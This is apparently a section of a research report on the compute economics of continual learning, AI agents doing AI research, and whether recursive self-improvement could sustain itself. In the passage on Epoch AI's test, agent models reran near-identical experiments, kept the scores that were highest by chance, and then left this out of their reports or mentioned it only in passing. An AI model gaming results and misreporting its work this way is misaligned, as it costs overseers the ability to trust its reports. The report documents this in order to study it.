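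Training may not make good use of an adapter's capacity. In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) updated a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model 32 times. Its score on a set of questions that require several facts rose from 7.1 to 16.4 per cent, and on a similar set from 9.1 to 12.8. These are real gains from a very small adapter, but the final scores are still low, and some of the improvement may come from learning the test's answer format.

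Adapters also work for reinforcement learning on very large models. *MinT* (2026), a report by the research group Mind Lab, describes training them on a model with 235 billion weights and another with about a trillion. The test on the larger model used a number puzzle, so it shows that the method runs at that scale but is little evidence of how well an adapter can learn a job. But Marek found, as described earlier, that an adapter learned less than full training and forgot more.

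Adapters seem sufficient for preferences, formats and narrow skills. Nobody in these studies ran the test that would settle Patel's question, which is to train an adapter on months of one customer's work and compare it with a full update.

### What frequent updates add

If an update changes the weights that produced a KV cache, the cache no longer matches the model. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of continuing to use the old cache. After 32 updates, the model scored 7.0 per cent on the first set of questions, so all of the gain had disappeared. Rereading the text with the new adapter restored the gain.

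Rereading can be expensive in long sessions. In the last section's example of a 50-step session, all the reading costs about $1.29 at Fable 5.2's prices. An update just before the last step would force the model to read the 100,000 tokens of history again, raising the cost by about 60 per cent. An operator can avoid this by letting open sessions finish with the old adapter, but must then keep two versions in memory.

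Partial rereading is another option. CacheReforge estimates which layers of the model an update has affected enough to matter, and recalculates only those. Over 32 updates, it recalculated an average of 5.4 per cent of the layers each time and kept most of the accuracy. Each request took 2.3 seconds, including the time to write the answer, compared with 4.2 seconds for full rereading.

*LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids rereading by putting the adapter only in the model's last layer. The caches for the earlier layers stay valid, and the system keeps enough information to rebuild the last layer's cache. For 32 sessions of 8,000 tokens each, this was 69 times as fast as rereading. But the extra record-keeping slows the model's ordinary writing by almost 5 per cent, so the method saves time overall only if updates come more often than about every 600 tokens. For hourly updates,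 rereading would take less time overall. The researchers didn't test how well an adapter confined to the last layer can learn.

Separate adapters use more computation than a shared model, even when the adapters don't change. If a thousand customers use the same 10,000-token manual with one shared model, the system can process the manual once and reuse the cache. With a thousand adapters, it generally has to process the manual and store the resulting cache a thousand times. Kliukovkin lists several attempts to share part of the cache between adapters, but most of them either give approximate results or require specially trained adapters.

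Updates can also make speculative decoding less effective. This technique uses a draft model, which saves time only when it correctly predicts what the main model would write, and its predictions get worse as the main model changes. Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* describes this problem in a service that produces new adapters every hour. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times, so a provider that lost it would need more racks to produce the same output. Baseten plans to train a matching draft model with every update, which adds to the training compute.

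Baseten merges each adapter into a full copy of the model before releasing it, because some model designs make it difficult to apply adapters correctly. The process takes about an hour and includes checks for damaged models and a live comparison with the previous version. Each customer's version needs its own copy of the weights, and its requests can't share a batch with other customers' requests, so the service doesn't yet get the main saving from adapters. Baseten says its next step is to keep one shared model in memory and choose an adapter for each request.

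## AI systems that improve AI software: what has been measured

Continual learning changes who pays for training and serving models, and when. AI-driven research could reduce the compute needed for both. In published tests, AI systems have tuned existing code, looked for better training methods, and carried out whole research projects. Only code tuning has produced clear savings so far, probably because a computer can score each attempt within minutes.

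### Tuning existing code

The best-documented savings come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores the result. Gemini models then propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, keeps the good ones, and shows some of them to the models as starting points for the next round.

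One task was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are half idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing machines so that less capacity is stranded this way. The team tested the formula in a simulator on records of past jobs, then put it into use and measured the result. It recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, a figure that covers its computing in general and not only its AI chips.

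AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about 5 per cent of it. The work also took engineers days instead of months, which saved labour but not compute.

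The chip code is a weaker example. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and the chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But the software Google uses later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve's version added little to the finished chip.

A 1 per cent saving is worth a lot to a company of Google's size, but it is small compared with the usual pace of research. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, it falls by 1 per cent about every three and a half days.

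### What agents add to well-tuned code

Later systems have tried to beat the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly on eight Nvidia chips. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026, four recent records were credited to AI agents in the contest's history. Successes like these are hard to interpret because people seldom publish the runs in which an agent found no improvement.

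In July, METR (2026) tried to measure how much agents achieve for a given budget. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which spending everything on the agent would produce the same improvement as spending everything on a human. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the human would achieve more with a larger one.

To estimate the human labour involved, METR interviewed two frequent contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 per cent. It also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

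The agents started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days on chip time and its own tokens. Training results vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries enough useless changes will find some that look good. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If none had any effect and each ran once, the best would still look about three standard deviations better than average. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

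The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer judged that changes accounting for 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's were good enough to accept. One of the rejected changes stopped training part of the network when the error was within about 0.001 of the target, which helps in this contest but has little use elsewhere. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips.

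The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At METR's middle estimate, $3,300 spent on Opus 4.8 bought the same improvement as $3,300 spent on a person. Someone who could use both would do better to switch to the person well before spending $3,300 on the agent, once another dollar spent on the agent brings less improvement than a dollar spent on the person. If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, running it twice wouldn't double the gain, because the second run would mostly find the same ones. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across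 all their records. A less wasteful set-up would lower the agents' costs, but METR doubts it would increase their largest gain.

Cutting 1.5 per cent from an 85-second run on eight chips saves about 10 chip-seconds, worth less than a cent. It would take about 1.4 million runs to recover $10,000. The same percentage of a $100 million training run would be worth $1.5 million, but only if the changes carried over. The maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and expected them to be less useful on other models.

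The study tested agents working alone, so a person working with an agent might do much better. The models it tested are also no longer the latest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But people had probably put less work into most of those tasks than into NanoGPT, which has had about 80 records.

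### A faster way to multiply matrices

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a method that needs fewer operations could directly save compute. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in which the number of operations grows as n^2.25. With the ordinary method it grows as n³, and with the best earlier method as about n^2.37. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

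For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical size in a language model, n³ is 512 times as large as n^2.25. That doesn't mean a chip could do the work 512 times as fast. An exponent describes how the work grows, and leaves out the constant that multiplies it. If the new method's constant is c times that of the ordinary method, the new method needs fewer operations only when

n^0.75 > c, so n > c^(4/3).

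The matrices would need more than 10,000 rows if the constant were a thousand times as large, and more than 100 million if it were a million times as large, which is far more than any matrix in current models has. The methods that held the earlier records have constants so large that nobody uses them in practice.

Even a method with a small constant can be poorly suited to real chips. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but it needs extra additions. Applying it once saves an eighth of the multiplications, yet AI software rarely uses it. AI chips have special circuits for multiplying small blocks in the ordinary way, while the extra additions run on slower circuits and move more data. The additions can also increase rounding errors, which matters because models already use low-precision numbers to save time. When a model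 generates answers for only a few users, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so fewer multiplications would hardly help.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. But the 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training came from a better rule for cutting matrices into blocks, which doesn't change the mathematics.

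The lower bound in the November proof rules out a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 2, which many researchers had expected to exist. It doesn't limit savings from other sources, such as smaller constants, lower precision or models that multiply fewer matrices. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence of what AI can do in mathematics than of any saving on chips.

### Inventing a training method

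A new training method can save far more compute than tuning, but an agent looking for one has to decide what to try as well as how to make it run. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to post-train a model. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

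Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced it. In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model learns only from a score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program. It works much like Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, except that the model acting as teacher sees this feedback instead of an expert's example.

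On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the rules, Sol's share fell to 15 per cent. Running time matters for compute because a method that improves a model more per step can still need more chip-hours if its steps take longer. Sol seems to have achieved even this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

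Both models' reports overstated the results. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the scores that were highest by chance, although they had written in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A company that used such agents would have to check every reported gain, which would take staff time and probably more chip time.

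Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had SDPO in their training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

The comparison sets a somewhat high bar for the models, because SDPO is a published success and most human attempts to invent a training method fail and are never reported. A human team with one try and 3,000 chip-hours might also have failed. Epoch AI has tested only one method so far, so the 15 per cent is better read as a sign that agents can't yet do this reliably than as a measure of how close they are.

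Following a known recipe seems to be easier. The Decoder reports that Sol, working on its own from a fairly vague prompt, post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. This replaces work by OpenAI's staff, but it isn't evidence that Luna's training took less compute. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's own tests.

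### Carrying out a whole research project

In a whole research project, an agent has to turn a question into experiments, interpret the results and write a paper, without being given a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), part of a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX. They gave agents two research questions that other scientists had worked on but not yet published. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers, and those scientists knew the subject well enough to grade the work.

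The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. The team saw the same kinds of failure when they repeated the test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and different software around it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote down their predictions before the runs, which makes the outcome harder to explain away.

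Two questions are a small sample, and the software around a model can change a result considerably. In an example from MINT Research, Sol's score on ARC, a puzzle test, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol also produced a sixth as many tokens. Still, the repeat with different software makes it less likely that a poor set-up explains the rejections. An agent that can do the engineering but not judge the results is useful to a researcher who can judge them, and the laboratories mostly use agents this way.

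### How much faster laboratory staff work

Code is the easiest part of an AI laboratory's work to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code into its software per day as in 2024. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and became steeper in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

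Extra code speeds up research only to the extent that research depends on code. Under a common economic formula, Cobb–Douglas, if coding makes up a share s of the work, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. Output doubles if that share is one third and rises by 41 per cent if it is one sixth. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

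Staff surveys give widely different estimates of the gain from AI. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median estimate was a 1.4- to 2-fold gain. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of around fourfold with its Mythos Preview model. They now informally report about twelvefold with the company's internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

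There are good reasons to think such answers are too high. In a METR trial, experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools were making them faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with them. The tools dated from early 2025 and today's are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still overestimate how much the tools help. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

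People may also be answering about the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose an experiment takes one day to code and three days to run. If AI makes the coding twelve times as fast, the researcher can truthfully report a twelvefold gain on the coding, but the whole experiment still takes a little over three days instead of four. Some of the extra work done with AI is also work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, so it is worth less than the work it is compared with.

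The Decoder reports that token output per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. This shows that researchers are using the model more, which adds to the compute that research takes.

### How much faster the models improve

The results of research are a better test of how much AI speeds it up than the effort put into it. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

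The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's version had understated the capabilities of the company's earlier models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

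Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were included. Based on the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share applies to the extra pace, the current rate of 1.9 times the old one would fall to about 1.2 times without AI. With the estimate of 1.4, it would fall to about 1.1. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so most of its effect must come from helping people.

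Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR's staff saw strong enough evidence to reach a conclusion, but they say that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work.

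Anthropic's public wording was more cautious than its private estimate. In an August report, it said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's range is wide, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters more for the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy than for the size of the effect.

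Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

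The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this means AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that people use the term inconsistently, and that some reserve it for research that AI has fully automated. Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with the October report if AI helped maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed. The remark may also reflect progress since the report, but it comes from an interview, which is much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

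### From faster progress to less compute

Only a few of these results are savings that a company has actually made:

| Evidence | What it measures | Compute saved in use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, scheduling | Capacity in Google's data centres | 0.7% of capacity |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | Training time | 1% of training time |
| METR's NanoGPT agents | Time for one small training run | None outside the test |
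| Matrix exponent of 9/4 | Growth in the number of operations | None shown |
| Epoch AI's method test | Score after similar training time | None |
| Staff output and surveys | Speed of work | None shown |
| METR at Anthropic | Growth in model ability | Not public |

The last row could matter far more than the others, because doubling the pace of progress implies a large change in efficiency. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, assumes that ability depends on effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress, so efficiency must grow more than twice as fast.

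If training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold, as in Ho's latest estimate, effective compute grows 40-fold a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, a 1,600-fold (40²) increase. If training compute still grew 4-fold, efficiency would have to grow 400-fold. That is 2.6 times as many doublings per year as before, in line with Cotra's own estimate of 2.5 to 3. Under the older estimate that efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, it would have to grow about 31-fold to double the pace.

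Cotra also estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. She assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula in which labour and experimental compute each have a share of one half, so finding new methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about tenfold because the easiest improvements are found first. That is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but the agreement is weak evidence because the formula is an assumption and the staff figure is informal.

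Anthropic probably could not train a model of last year's ability with 1/31 or 1/400 of last year's compute, as a 31- or 400-fold gain would imply. The calculation assumes that each point on the index corresponds to a fixed multiple of effective compute, which may not hold for gains from reinforcement learning on well-specified tasks. Some methods also help only in large training runs. At an acceleration of 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives an efficiency gain of only 3.6- to 14-fold a year, which is hard to distinguish from the old trend.

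A laboratory could settle the matter with a direct measurement, by retraining a model to the same level of ability with its latest methods every few months and publishing the compute it took. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns in the field. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of this growth, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

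## The compute that automated research needs, and whether its gains compound

A laboratory that uses AI systems to do research needs more chips, both to run the systems and for their experiments. How many more depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments, and on whether each gain in AI ability helps researchers find the next one.

### Where research compute goes

Most of the compute that AI companies use for research and development (R&D) doesn't go into training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on inference. It estimated that the final training runs for released models cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of the R&D spending. The largest of these runs was probably GPT-4.5's, which cost about $350 million if it used 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, figures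 near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, computer-generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI didn't release. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

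| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because the final run for one of its video models may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12 per cent. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to look for errors.

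If OpenAI had needed only a tenth as much compute for its final training runs in 2024, with nothing else changed, its R&D compute would have fallen by only 9 per cent. Training methods that use less compute also reduce the compute needed for many experiments, but a laboratory can respond by running more of them. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

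Anthropic also spends more on compute for research than for serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of which is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

### Chips for the AI researchers

Running AI systems as research staff is a newer use of chips. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. It didn't publish the starting or current share, but the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent, for example. OpenAI also warns that growth in use doesn't measure research progress on its own.

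OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work.

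The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. So far, more AI labour has come with more experiments. OpenAI also had much more compute than before, which may explain part of the increase.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. One week at one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that when a research project needs fewer chips, researchers quickly use them for other projects.

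### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The main dispute about automated research is whether a laboratory with far more researchers, but no more chips, would make much faster progress. More researchers could design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas earlier and learn more from small tests. But some ideas eventually need tests that use a great deal of compute, however clever the researchers are.

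Economists describe the two possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one holds back the whole. With equal weights on experimental compute E and labour L, a common formula for research effort is

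R = (½Eᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula from the previous section. The table shows what happens if labour grows while experimental compute stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Gain from an extra hour of experimental compute, with 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times as large |
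| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 3.2 times as large |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times | 2.1 times as large |

If labour and compute are complements, research effort could never more than double, even with a million AI researchers. If they are substitutes, a fixed stock of chips is much less of an obstacle. In both cases, extra labour makes additional experimental compute more useful.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more compute per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

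But useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, by dividing its research compute by its training compute. By this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

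Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which estimate is right, and the data aren't enough to tell. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction has little effect on the result, because the method compares proportional changes within each company. Assuming that the fraction never changed is a more serious problem, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for a decade. The second estimate therefore can't show how companies responded when that number changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

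A laboratory could answer the question better by randomly assigning more researchers to some teams and more compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The case for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI progress could speed up even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would then find still better algorithms.

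Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of research effort eventually produces 1.2 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Those 1.2 doublings provide 1.2 doublings of AI researchers, which lead to 1.44 doublings of efficiency, then 1.73. If each doubling of effort produces only 0.8, the next rounds bring 0.64 and 0.51, and progress slows. The standard argument, as Epoch AI explains, rests on a historical estimate of this ratio, which compares the growth of algorithm quality with the growth of the research inputs behind it. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1.

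They measure research effort by the number of human researchers, but the compute for experiments was growing too. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Each doubling of effort then appears to produce 1.6 doublings of efficiency. If experimental compute also triples and contributes half of research effort, total effort grows 2.4-fold a year, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Once the supply of chips is fixed, only the labour half can grow, so doubling the number of AI researchers produces only 0.6 doublings of efficiency. Counting experimental compute therefore changes the forecast in this example from acceleration to a slowdown.

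The case for explosive progress is even weaker if compute and labour are complements. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then explode only if past discoveries made proportional improvements easier to find. They think this is implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause the explosion. If compute and labour are substitutes, Eth and Davidson's argument largely holds.

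Running more copies of an AI researcher is also different from making it more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another. Efficiency gains let a laboratory use more AI labour on tasks AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the set of tasks that only people can do. Thousands of extra coding agents may achieve little if people still have to choose every research direction. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it does not address whether the agents would run short of chips.

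### When gains sustain themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, turns the dispute into a condition that laboratories could test. The question is whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The feedback runs through three links, each measured by an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 per cent change in another:

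- the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually grows when research effort grows
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency
- the response of research effort to AI capability.

A gain in efficiency passes through all three links before it leads to another gain, so their strengths multiply. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × capability response × research response > 1.

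Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both as threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the ECI. Across past models, each 1 per cent increase in training compute was associated with a rise of about 0.065 ECI points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so the second elasticity is 6.5.

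There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, so they work out how strong it would have to be. If g is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point, the condition is

1 × 6.5 × g > 1, so g > 0.15.

Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. The process continues at the same pace only if the better model makes research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

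For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, each point has multiplied productivity by an average of 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold.

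Feedback below the threshold still increases the gains from research. At 9 per cent a point, the product of the three links is about 0.56, so each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about half as large. If those links stayed constant, a 1 per cent increase in outside research inputs would eventually raise efficiency by 2.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without the feedback. Progress would still depend on growth in chips and staff.

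### How much the result depends on its inputs

Small changes to the calculation can reverse the answer.

| Change to the calculation | Gain per point needed | Gain per point observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 4.3-fold a year | 20% | 9% |
| All of the staff's gain came from the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Human labour is a quarter of research effort | 15% | 2% |

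The tenfold rate is Ho's latest estimate for all of training. If efficiency grows that fast while research effort only triples, the returns to research are about twice what Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the observed gain is already above the threshold.

Research effort is probably also growing more than threefold, given how quickly OpenAI's use of coding agents has risen. If inference for these agents is a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, total effort grows 4.3-fold. The threshold then rises to 20 per cent unless efficiency also grows faster.

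An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because only recent models are good enough to help much.

The staff productivity figure overstates the gain in research, though, because labour is only one input. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026. If half of the compute went to research, staff accounted for at most about a quarter of research spending. In the model, an input's share of efficient spending equals its effect on research, so making staff four times as productive would raise research effort only about 1.4-fold, or 2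 per cent a point.

This last correction seems the best supported, since Cunningham and colleagues themselves note that research gains less than staff productivity does. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Another problem is that the survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead over the older model.

Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain. If labour makes up a quarter of research effort, the rise from fourfold to twelvefold adds about a third to total effort. That would pass the 15 per cent threshold only if the rise took fewer than two ECI points. The published evidence therefore suggests that the feedback is growing but is too weak to sustain acceleration without more chips, though the laboratories' own data could overturn this conclusion.

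### Ceilings, remaining costs and the need for scale

A laboratory that crosses the threshold may not stay above it, because some improvements have a limit, such as full use of a chip's capacity. Cleaning up training text also seems to be mostly a one-time gain, but researchers may be able to keep producing better practice problems for post-training.

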